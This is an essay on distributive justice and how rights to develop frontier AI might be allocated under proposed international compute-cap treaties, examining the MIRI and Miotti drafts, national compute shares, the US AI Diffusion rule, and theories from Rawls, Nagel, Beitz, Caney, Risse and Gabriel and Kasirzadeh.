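# Distributive justice and the allocation of rights to develop frontier AI

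## What a right to develop frontier AI would be

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that studies how goods, burdens and opportunities should be shared among those with a claim to them. It is usually applied to income, land and health care within one country. Between countries, it has come up most sharply over climate change, where governments have to divide a limited amount of permissible emissions. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, could present governments with a similar problem. Several research groups have proposed treaties that would halt or tightly limit work on such systems, because they fear that later systems could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. If states signed such a treaty and it still allowed some frontier development, someone would have to decide which countries could carry it out.

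No treaty of this kind exists. The leading proposals cover verification at length but shares very little, so anyone studying how to allocate shares has to rely largely on argument, with some help from regimes that rationed other things. The candidate rules are easy to list: an equal share for every state, or shares by population, existing capability, need, or demonstrated competence at making AI safe. It is harder to specify what such a rule would divide, and that depends on how developers build these systems.

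### Training, compute and what a cap does

To train a modern AI model, a developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and uses computers to make small, repeated changes to them until the model performs well on huge quantities of data. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and call the computing power it uses "compute".

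These sizes are easier to grasp as the time a given number of chips would need. The usual unit for counting chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and people measure clusters of other chips in "H100-equivalents". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take them twenty years. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and about thirty models had passed that threshold by 2025, according to the *Summary* (2026) of the same agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work. Frontier developers therefore need thousands of chips working together,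 and few organisations have them.

No international rule currently limits the size of a training run. A state that wants a frontier model needs money, chips, electricity and skilled people, and the United States may refuse to sell it the chips, but that state's project does not reduce any other country's legal freedom to start one. If states agreed to cap the total amount of frontier development, a development right would be a permission to use part of that total, and granting one country's request would become a reason to refuse another's.

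Negotiators could cap the size of each training run, say at 10^24 FLOP, or the world's total training compute, say at 10^27 FLOP a year. Only a cap on the total creates a fixed quantity to divide. Under a cap on run size, anyone could conduct as many smaller runs as they could afford, so the scarce thing would be permission to exceed the cap, or approval for a run just below it that inspectors insist on reviewing first.

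Drafters count compute mostly because they lack a better measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training. Training operations can be counted in advance, and the chips that perform them are hard to produce in secret. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

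Compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly ninety times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). So a right to a fixed amount of compute grows more valuable each year, unless the same treaty also limits the research that makes training more efficient.

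### The drafts on the table

MIRI's draft agreement does withhold this right. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to control it, which the drafters think could take decades. States that joined would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer would have to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, hand over its code, give inspectors access to the data and wait for approval. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. Developers could modify models that predate the agreement, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP. Member states would also move every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and restrict research into better training methods.

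These numbers are deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, and neither was the most capable model of its day. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would thus end frontier development as the industry now practises it. The only development rights left above the line would be exceptions, which a technical body could grant for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director judged safe.

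The drafters have published two versions of how that body would grant an exception. The version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds majority of an Executive Council. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, the technical body decides, and any member of the council can veto. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could block an exception under both versions. If the council grew to nine, six members could grant an exception over the objection of the United States under the website's rule, but the United States could block it alone under the paper's rule.

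The versions also differ on ordinary approvals below 10^24. Under the website's text, thirty days of silence counts as consent, though the agency may extend the period. The paper would require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

The earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), drafted with the policy researcher Akash Wasil, has the same upper threshold. A "Moratorium Threshold" starts at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21, and between the two a developer must show that it has suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Miotti and Wasil did not restrict research. They expected training to get cheaper and planned to lower the thresholds at yearly conferences, so that permitted compute would shrink as its value rose. An international agency could lift the moratorium on "compelling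 evidence" that human-level and more advanced AI could be built safely. The treaty text does not specify who would then build it.

Miotti's treaty would forbid developing, possessing or using systems above the threshold, whereas MIRI's draft would let companies go on running the models they had trained before the agreement. The distributive consequences of this difference get little attention in either draft. Under MIRI's, a country with large models at the date of signing would keep them. Other countries could rent access or download the models whose developers had released them, but could not train their own equivalents while the agreement lasted. Without anyone having argued for it, the result would be a form of grandfathering, which gives each party a share in proportion to what it already has.

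Neither text lists national shares. MIRI's draft comes closest to a distributive rule in its distinction between members and outsiders. Only parties to the agreement could own or operate the chips that require supervision, so a country would have to join to hold any right to develop frontier AI.

### Licences, quotas, votes and benefits

A regime of this sort would distribute four things, and a country could do well on one and badly on the rest.

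A licence is permission to run a frontier project. The licensing body can change the number of licences but cannot divide one. At the extreme, there would be a single licence for the whole world. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one secure institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Licences can also carry conditions. The policy paper *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that companies below the global cap, but above a lower threshold, produce affirmative evidence of safety before they can proceed.

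A compute quota, like an emissions allowance, is an amount that the holder may use, in this case of training compute. The licensing body can set quotas of any size and reduce everyone's by, say, five per cent in a bad year. If the rules allowed it, holders could sell, lend or save what they did not need. Neither of the treaty drafts contains quotas.

Votes in the licensing body decide everything that the treaty leaves open, including who gets licences and quotas later. In MIRI's draft, council decisions need consensus, each member can veto the technical body, and the council may invite other states to join its debates and see sensitive information without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", and they expect powerful states to bargain for further seats. Council members alone would fund the regular budget. A state without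 a frontier developer might still care a great deal about having a vote, since the rules on what counts as safe or as an exception would bind it too.

Benefits are the income, services and access that frontier AI yields. A trained model can serve many countries at once, so benefits are easier to divide than licences, and the proposals treat the two separately. Under MAGIC, one institution would develop frontier AI and all signatories would share the benefits "equitably", a word that Hausenloy and colleagues leave undefined in their summary of the plan. Miotti asks parties only to work in good faith towards global distribution of the benefits. MIRI's drafters refer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose preamble affirms that the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all parties, whether or not they have nuclear weapons.

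One of the main disputes in this area is how far benefit sharing (income, access or services without the right to build) can replace a licence. For many purposes it can. A hospital in Nairobi that wants a diagnostic model gains nothing from the model having been trained in Kenya. But a licence holder also acquires skills, decides how the system behaves and can withdraw the service, and it may gain a military advantage that no payment would offset. A government that worries mainly about income could reasonably accept benefit sharing, while one that worries about dependence would think it left the country dependent on licence holders.

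### The smallest useful quota

Quotas can be divided into very small shares, but frontier work requires a minimum amount of compute. If the world may use Q units of compute for frontier training in a year, and one competitive run requires m units, then at most Q/m holders can each conduct a run that year, however the licensing body allocates the shares.

Suppose the total quota Q is 10^27 FLOP and the minimum for a frontier model m is 10^26, ten times the threshold that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. These round numbers are illustrative and don't come from any proposal. Ten holders with equal quotas could train one frontier model each. If the licensing body instead split the total equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about 5×10^24 FLOP, roughly what gpt-oss-120B took and about a twentieth of a frontier run. No state would then have a frontier project, so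 the effect on frontier development would be the same as a ban.

The holder of a quota below the minimum could still train smaller models for local languages or medicine. If the rules allowed saving, it could save its allowance for one run, though in this example that would take nineteen years. It could sell the quota to a country close to the minimum, which would make the quota a claim to income. Or about twenty states could pool their quotas in a joint project, and each would then hold a vote in the project and a share of its output. The minimum therefore tends to turn quotas into one of the other three goods, and a licensing body that wanted small states to have real capability would have to plan for pooling from the start.

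The height of the cap matters as much as how the rights under it are divided. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100s would finish the largest lawful run in about twelve days. Those chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, which many middle-income governments could afford. With a cap that low, the lumpiness mostly disappears, and the remaining barrier for a state is refusal by the inspectors. At a limit a hundred or a thousand times higher, cost and scale would exclude most states before anyone reviewed their applications.

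The minimum also changes over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a holder with a tenth of m could match today's frontier in a little over two years. By then the leaders would have moved the frontier with the same efficiency gains and more compute, so the holder would close the gap only if the treaty stopped the leaders from advancing.

The real requirement is also higher than m, because developers use compute for experiments before the final run and for serving users after it. A quota that covered only the final run would suit a state that already knew exactly what to do, and very few states do.

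### Who holds the compute now

The United States holds most of the world's compute, and its lead is growing. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up there, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to the 27 October 2026 estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026 the American share of new compute rose to 78%, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote about the same release in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its share of computing power is lower because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

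An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips) and China 15%. That estimate counts clusters by location, while the newer one counts chip deliveries, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not show that China's position worsened by a third. In both estimates, traditional leaders in scientific computing, such as Germany and Japan, are far behind.

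The gap is even wider among the largest data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that only three of the sixty largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The writer Dror Poleg broke down the estimated training compute of frontier models by country and found that the United States and China together accounted for nearly all of it.

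Stanford HAI estimates total AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the world's 18 per cent share is about three million, on paper enough for many frontier training runs. But those chips are spread across dozens of countries and are already used for other work, and some belong to American cloud companies.

National figures do not show who owns the compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that customers in other countries can use many AI clusters through the cloud, so a cluster's location does not determine who benefits from it. This caveat applies to every figure by country. Epoch AI judges that a large part of the world's AI compute is used outside the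 top frontier companies, though their share is rising quickly.

The baseline is uncertain enough to matter to negotiators. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. A licensing body that asked states to declare their chips would be asking China to declare the smuggled ones too.

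### A ceiling by country: the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department tried to set compute limits country by country through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau administers American export controls, which cover most of the world's advanced chips because Nvidia and its main competitors are American firms. The rule required a licence to export these chips to any country, with some exceptions, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains. It also put new controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

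The exceptions determined who could buy advanced chips, and they divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy more or less freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland, came under a national ceiling, which the White House described at the time as the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the ceiling, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its ceiling.

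The ceiling would be a sizable compute quota. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks. But a national ceiling covers every buyer in the country, so the run would be possible only if one developer, or several that cooperated, held all the chips. The ceiling also limited the number of chips, whereas a treaty quota would limit the number of operations. A country that kept its 50,000 chips busy could perform more than 10^27 FLOP every year.

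Within the middle group, the ceiling was the same for India, with 1.4 billion people, as for Switzerland, with nine million. Washington assigned countries to groups by how far it trusted their governments to keep the chips and models from its rivals. The rule therefore combined equal shares per state with a ranking by political alignment. Washington wrote it alone, and the countries under the ceiling had no vote on it.

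The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. That month, under the Trump administration, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The rule's ceilings therefore provide no evidence about whether countries would have respected or evaded them. The idea of dividing compute by political alignment has survived. For instance, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), urges democracies to pull ahead while they can.

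### Who has a claim, to what, and on what ground

A principle of distributive justice for development rights has to identify the claimants before it sets a formula for their shares. States are the obvious claimants because they sign treaties. But a rule that allocates shares by population seems to rest on the claims of individual people, with governments holding the shares on their behalf, which raises the question of what happens when a government uses its share against its own citizens. Companies may also claim shares, since they own most of the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take control of chips through the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Under that approach, a company has a claim to compensation but not to a licence.

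What is being claimed matters as much, because a ground that supports a claim to one thing may not support a claim to another. A poor country's need is a strong reason to give it access to medical AI but a much weaker reason to let it train a frontier model. A good safety record is a reason to trust a developer with a licence, but it is hard to see why it should entitle the developer's home country to a larger share of the income. Much apparent disagreement over "shares" arises because people have different things in mind to be shared.

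A right to develop frontier AI also needs a ground, a fact about the claimant that justifies its share. This is different from an explanation of why the claimant is likely to get that share. The case in MIRI's draft for giving the United States and China the only two initial votes is that no agreement would work without them. That may well be true, and may be a good reason to accept the arrangement, but it does not show that the two countries are entitled to it. Similarly, American officials could have explained the 50,000-chip ceiling to the Swiss government in terms of American security, but a principle of justice would have to offer the Swiss a reason that did not depend on taking the American side.

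A ground for allocating rights also needs a measure, and the choice of measure can change the shares substantially. If the licensing body allocated shares in proportion to existing compute, China would get about 10% based on computing power delivered since 2022, or about 18% based on the number of chips. The body would also have to decide whether smuggled chips should count toward China's share.

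## Whether justice between countries governs the allocation

The Swiss government could demand a reason of justice for its chip ceiling only if countries, or the people in them, owe one another such reasons. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s. Nearly all accept some duties across borders, such as keeping treaties and rescuing people from famine, but they disagree about whether these include duties of distributive justice. If distributive justice stops at the border, a treaty that gave every frontier licence to two countries might be imprudent or ungenerous, but the division itself would not be unjust.

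Most works in this dispute predate frontier AI. They set out principles for trade, aid and immigration, so any conclusion about development rights is an inference from those principles.

### Rawls and the duty of assistance

The American philosopher John Rawls set the terms of the debate. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would accept economic inequalities only where these gave the worst-off group the best prospects it could have. This rule, the difference principle, applies to the institutions of a single state. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) Rawls ran a similar thought experiment for relations between countries, in which the parties represent whole peoples. They agree to respect one another as equals, keep treaties, refrain from aggression and assist "burdened"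 societies, whose circumstances prevent them from maintaining a just or decent political regime, but they adopt no difference principle between countries.

Rawls's duty of assistance ends once a society can run a decent regime. Richer countries then owe it nothing more on this ground, however large the gap in wealth. Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, agrees that the duty should have a cut-off but thinks Rawls set it too low.

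In *Global Justice*, a survey of the field, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse (2011) endorses Leif Wenar's explanation of why Rawls treats the two cases so differently. On this account, Rawls thought that institutions should coerce people only on terms that fit how those people see themselves. Citizens of a democracy see one another as free and equal members of one society, but the world's population does not.

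Under Rawls's theory, peoples would have claims, but individuals would have no direct ones. The duty of assistance is owed to burdened societies, so Chile, which has working institutions, could not use it to claim a compute quota. A burdened society could claim AI services that helped it run courts, schools or a tax office, but it would seldom need to train a frontier model for that. Equal respect between peoples might help Chile more. Chile could object to treaty rules that gave it a subordinate status, but this would not entitle it to any particular amount of compute.

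Critics dispute Rawls's choice of peoples as the claimants. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Thomas Pogge points out that Rawls's international thought experiment represents peoples, while his domestic one represents persons, and that it admits only peoples with liberal or decent institutions. Beitz (2000) objects that Rawls treats societies as moral agents with interests of their own. This objection has some force here, because if the claimant is a people, a quota could satisfy justice even when nearly all the gains went to a small elite, as long as the regime met Rawls's standard of decency.

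### Nagel's argument that justice needs a state

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel takes a still more restrictive position. *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel 2015), the Spanish edition of his 2005 essay "The Problem of Global Justice", begins with Thomas Hobbes's idea that justice cannot exist without a state. On this view, just institutions depend on large numbers of people following the same rules, and people can rely on one another to do so only if a sovereign makes and enforces the law.

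That alone would not put Nagel at odds with cosmopolitans, who hold that duties of justice run between all human beings. A cosmopolitan could agree with Hobbes and regret that there is no world government. Nagel thinks there may be nothing of that kind to regret, because of what he believes makes inequality objectionable inside a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, and it expects them to accept its authority even when they disagree. Citizens are therefore subject to the system and, in a sense, its joint authors. Because they share responsibility for it, they can ask why they should uphold it when it gives some of them worse prospects through an accident of birth.

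Nagel argues that foreigners cannot ask this, even when a state's decisions affect them deeply. For example, a rich country's immigration policy may determine the course of a foreigner's life, but the country enforces it against him without claiming to act in his name or asking him to accept it. The country must respect his human rights, and in extreme cases such as asylum it may have to admit him, but it need not give his interests the same weight as those of its citizens.

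Nagel argues that treaties do not create duties of socio-economic justice between people in different countries, because governments negotiate them in their own interest and each answers to its own citizens for the result. He holds this view even when staying out of a treaty would badly harm a state. For example, he denies that the World Trade Organization (WTO) creates such duties between an American and the Filipino worker who assembled his computer.

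On this view, no state or person could claim a just share of frontier development. Governments would bargain, and any agreement they reached would be acceptable if it respected human rights and did not harm outsiders. But Nagel thinks humane concern should temper such bargaining, and he calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers in ways that shut poor countries' products out of the market. It would presumably be just as indecent for members of a licensing regime to use it to price poor countries out of AI services. Nagel concedes that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries, but he says this does not make it false and thinks it is probably correct.

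### When a licensing body gives orders

Suppose a group of engineers in Kenya wants to train a model above the cap and the licensing body refuses. If they went ahead, someone would seize their chips or arrest them. This looks like the kind of coercion that Nagel's argument depends on.

Nagel could answer that if Kenya joined the treaty, its parliament would have ratified the ban and its police would enforce it, so the engineers should take their complaint to their own government. He says much the same of the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Court of Justice, whose decisions national courts enforce. States have given these institutions some authority, but the institutions still act for states. If Kenya stayed out and other countries merely refused to sell it chips, the case would resemble immigration restrictions, since those countries would not be asking Kenyans to accept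 anything.

So the countries with no say in the regime would have the weakest claims against it, which is hard to believe. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review article on American limits on chips and models, reaches the opposite conclusion about export controls. It takes the philosopher Laura Valentini's argument that coercion is incompatible with equal respect if it cannot be justified to everyone subject to it, and applies it to Washington's decisions about who may buy chips. Nagel could agree that some export controls wrong foreigners, for instance by endangering their lives, but he would deny that the wrong gives them a claim to equal treatment.

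A strong licensing body is a harder case for Nagel than a trade organisation. It would claim authority over every large training run in the world, defend its bans as protection for all of humanity, and expect people everywhere to obey them, including engineers who were sure their own project was safe. Nagel argues in a footnote that a colonial or occupying government owes justice to people who had no part in making its laws. Such a government claims to rule by law and in its subjects' interest, and it expects them to support that law, so in some sense it rules in their name. The same could be said of the licensing body.

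Much would depend on how the body worked. The paper version of MIRI's draft requires signatures from American and Chinese inspectors. If a Kenyan team had to wait for those signatures, it would be subject to officials who did not answer to Kenya's government, and Nagel could no longer say that the team should look to its own parliament for a full justification.

The comparison with colonial rule has limits, because a colonial government controls most of public life and a licensing body would control one activity. Risse thinks state coercion is special because of how directly and pervasively a state enforces its law, and how much people depend on it to realise their basic rights. The body's inspectors could act directly, but their authority would be far from pervasive. Nagel also rejects the idea that weaker institutions create weaker duties of justice. He thinks one must choose between the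 cosmopolitan view and the view that people owe full duties of justice only to their fellow citizens.

That choice seems too stark for a body of this kind. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, reply to Nagel with cases involving the International Labour Organization and the WTO, and defend global principles that require more than humanitarian aid but less than justice within a state. On their approach, a licensing body could owe everyone under its authority a justification for how it divided development rights without having to equalise their incomes. The argument from coercion is therefore strong against a body that inspects and refuses projects on its own authority, but weak against a loose treaty that each government enforces for itself.

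Nagel himself expects any international authority able to impose its decisions to face demands for justice in how it shares burdens and benefits, and he thinks rich countries resist such authorities partly for that reason. He predicts that powerful states will first create unjust global institutions and that others will reform them later. This order is riskier with frontier AI than with trade, because if the systems became as powerful as MIRI's drafters fear, the first licence holders might gain enough of an advantage to block any later reform.

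### Claims that cross borders

The American political theorist Charles Beitz accepts Rawls's method but rejects limiting its principles of justice to individual countries. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argued that trade and investment had tied countries into a single system, with its own regulating institutions and large effects on who gets what. If Rawls's principles are right for a society, he argued, they are right for that system too, and confining them to each country would in effect tax poor nations so that people elsewhere could live under just regimes. Risse describes Beitz's replies to two objections. Beitz held that the lack of an effective world government makes the principles harder to implement but not inapplicable. He also rejected the suggestion that rich countries deserve their wealth because of superior organisation or technology, arguing that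 these advantages are as morally arbitrary as inherited talent or class.

Beitz's global difference principle concerns the prospects of individual people, so it would permit a very unequal allocation of licences between countries. If two licences, with a levy on their income to pay for health care in poor countries, left the world's worst-off people with better prospects than ten licences spread across the continents, the principle would favour the two. The comparison would have to include more than money, because Rawls measured people's prospects partly by their powers and opportunities. People in a country that depended on two foreign suppliers might have more income but fewer powers and opportunities.

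In *Real world justice* (Pogge, 2005), Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries are deeply implicated in severe poverty through the economic order their governments have imposed. He therefore considers it a serious error to treat poverty as a matter of assistance rather than harm, as Rawls does. Pogge has proposed a Global Resource Dividend, a tax on the extraction of natural resources, and calculated that $312 billion a year, about 1.2% of rich economies' income, would raise everyone living on less than a dollar a day to two dollars. Applied to AI, his argument would make the governments that wrote a licensing treaty responsible for any hardship that another workable treaty would have avoided, and the people who suffered it would have a claim against them.

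Risse has two doubts about Pogge's argument that carry over to AI. The first is that a claim of harm needs a baseline for comparison. The global economic order coincided with a fall in the share of people living on less than a dollar a day, from 42% in 1950 to 17% in 1992, and nobody can say how the world would have fared without colonialism. This objection applies less to a licensing treaty, because negotiators could compare the likely effects of rival drafts. Risse's second doubt is about the remedy, since money does little without the institutions to spend it well. Similarly, a compute quota would do little for a country without enough engineers or reliable electricity.

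The British political theorist Simon Caney thinks that justice between countries does not depend on economic ties. He imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one rich and one very poor. Two people with the same abilities and needs, one in each society, have very different lives, and Caney finds nothing about either person that makes this fair. In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) he adds that the usual arguments for civil and political rights rest on features that all human beings share, such as the capacity to lead a fulfilling life, so it would be incoherent to use those arguments and then grant the rights only to one's compatriots.

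Caney would count every human being as a claimant, including people whose governments stayed outside the treaty. In his view, a government's refusal to join might justify denying it chips, as MIRI's draft would, but its citizens would still have a claim to a fair share of what AI produces.

Risse replies that it matters what people are claiming. For someone to have a claim to something, it must be important to them, and there must also be a reason why others have to provide it. Shared humanity is such a reason for basic needs, but it is much harder to justify a claim about how one person's share compares with another's on that basis alone. Such claims are easier to support when people take part in the same practice.

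A claim to a share of capped compute is comparative, but this does not clearly favour Nagel, because the cap would itself create a shared practice. It would bind all developers to one limit and make them rivals for what it allowed. Someone who rejected Caney's argument could therefore still hold that the parties to a cap owe each other a fair division of the total.

Risse's own view, which he calls pluralist internationalism, allows for this. He thinks justice has several grounds, each with its own claimants and principles. Shared membership of a state creates the strongest duties, and subjection to the global trade regime creates weaker ones. Common humanity is a third ground, which does not depend on institutions. He also wants philosophers to revive the 17th-century idea that humanity owns the earth collectively. If justice has several grounds, a licensing regime would give those it bound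 further claims on one another. Common humanity would support everyone's access to medical or educational AI, whether or not their country had joined the regime. Collective ownership might justify a payment for the minerals and energy that data centres use, though not obviously a share in the chips, which people designed and made.

The advantage of this view is that licences, quotas, votes and benefits need not all follow one rule. The drawback, which Risse acknowledges, is that it gives up the idea of a single relationship in which people either do or do not owe each other justice. His 2011 outline also offers no method for settling conflicts between grounds of justice. If common humanity were a reason to spend the proceeds of AI on the poorest countries, and membership of the regime a reason to divide them equally among its members, negotiators would still have to decide how much weight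 to give each.

### A claim to the benefits

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026), Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to avoid choosing between these theories. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose obligations are at issue. They defend the "Central Claim" that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies that transform many areas of life and could do enormous good. They open with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London kept secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers copy its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for their claim and think that each covers gaps in the others.

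They begin with human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, but they base their argument on a narrower set of basic needs, such as nutrition, health and education. They argue that people have a claim to a technology when it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet these needs. They concede that AI does not yet meet the strict test of necessity for most uses. Human rights law places the duty to meet these needs mainly on states, but they argue that it passes to whoever has the capacity to help, including technologists, when states fail. The argument supports no further claims once everyone's basic needs are met.

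Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such ceiling. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would tell developers to spread the benefits as widely as possible. Many people find this too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a weaker principle that you should do something extraordinarily good if you can do it with little sacrifice. The obvious objection is that frontier AI is very expensive to build. They reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, but admit that some philosophers think the absolute cost is what matters. This is one of the weaker points in the paper, because a developer that has spent billions can hardly regard giving up its returns as a minor sacrifice, whatever others gain.

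Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the circumstances of birth is close to Caney's. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country, and has done nothing to deserve it. Critics could ask why the remedy should be technology when money might work as well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that access to earlier technologies such as electricity strongly shaped countries' prospects, and that the financial transfers that might work instead are not happening. They accept that some philosophers see the unfairness but deny that it creates a duty for anyone in particular.

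Another argument is that developers owe something back because they draw on the "global tree of knowledge", the stock of ideas that every inventor inherits and the worldwide network of teachers, miners, taxpayers and researchers that keeps it growing. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that people do not incur debts merely by receiving public goods they never asked for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do more than receive public goods, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. It is less clear that everyone contributes, such as small children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer partly on the practical ground that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best way to compensate contributors is to share the benefits with everyone.

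The last argument builds on Beitz and Pogge. The world economy involves large-scale cooperation, has coercive rules and affects people who never chose to join it, so principles of justice apply to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open which principles are correct, because they think the present economy fails even the modest ones. Developers gain from that economy and have unusual power to change its results, so they share the duty to repair it.

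Nagel could accept some of this, because his minimal morality includes rescue and basic human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him in support of their first argument. He would reject their last argument and the argument from birth, since both treat inequality between people in different countries as a matter of justice. So if Nagel is right, the claim to benefit is reduced to a claim to essential services for people in serious need. The larger claim, that even comfortable people in Chile or Portugal must share in the gains, depends on one of the more contested arguments.

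The Central Claim also allows inventors and investors to receive more than others, and rules out only an exclusive right to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how the benefits should be shared, mentioning ordinary markets, subsidised access, partnerships to widen access to computing power, and a trust that would redirect part of AI's profits to everyone.

### From benefiting to developing

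Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to benefit from "a right to say how this technology is governed", though they think people probably have both. A right to develop the technology differs from either. Most people, for example, have a strong claim to safe electricity but no claim to run a nuclear reactor. Deriving a right to develop from a claim to benefit therefore requires a further premise, and there are several candidates.

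The most direct argument for giving more countries development rights is that some people cannot benefit from AI unless they build it themselves. Commercial developers may neglect a language with few speakers or a disease that affects only poor countries. This is a good reason to let a country adapt existing models or train small ones, which the treaty drafts mostly permit, subject to review above a certain size. But it is a weak reason to license another frontier project, because a fund could pay an existing licence holder to do the work.

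A second candidate is that a benefit is not secure if someone else can withdraw it. *Silicon Borders* gives the example of Starlink, the satellite network on which Ukraine's army depends, and quotes its owner, Elon Musk, saying that the whole front line would collapse if he switched it off. A country that reached frontier AI only through foreign servers would be in a similar position. Developing its own frontier AI would be one remedy, but the licensing body could instead require suppliers to deposit a copy of the model's weights in the importing country. This would protect the country from being cut off, though not from falling behind when the next model came out. The premise therefore also has to include the claim that no such guarantee would be credible.

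A more ambitious premise is that frontier AI gives its holders power over others, and that no payment makes up for living under someone else's power. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list non-domination among the arguments they had no room to develop. If the argument is sound, it counts against leaving all development to one or two countries, but it does not show that every country should have a project. It is a stronger argument for giving countries votes over a shared project than for giving each a licence, because joint control, as proposed for MAGIC, might protect small states better than individual quotas, which most of them could not afford to use.

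The remaining candidate counts the ability to build AI among the things people have a claim to. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue from human rights law, Rawls and the capabilities approach, which judges justice by what people are able to do and be. They conclude that closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries is a duty of international cooperation, not charity. They would judge an arrangement by how it shares benefits and costs, whether it builds capacity, and whether it gives poorer countries a voice in setting standards. This comes closest to a claim to develop AI, but the measures they propose, such as phased access to compute and the use of models with published weights, would build skills well below the frontier.

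All four premises face the same objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that when a technology is dangerous, its developers may restrict the knowledge behind it and share the benefits as tools or services instead. Anyone who shares the treaty drafters' fear of frontier development has a reason to prefer benefit sharing to more licences, while those who reject that fear have little reason to accept a cap.

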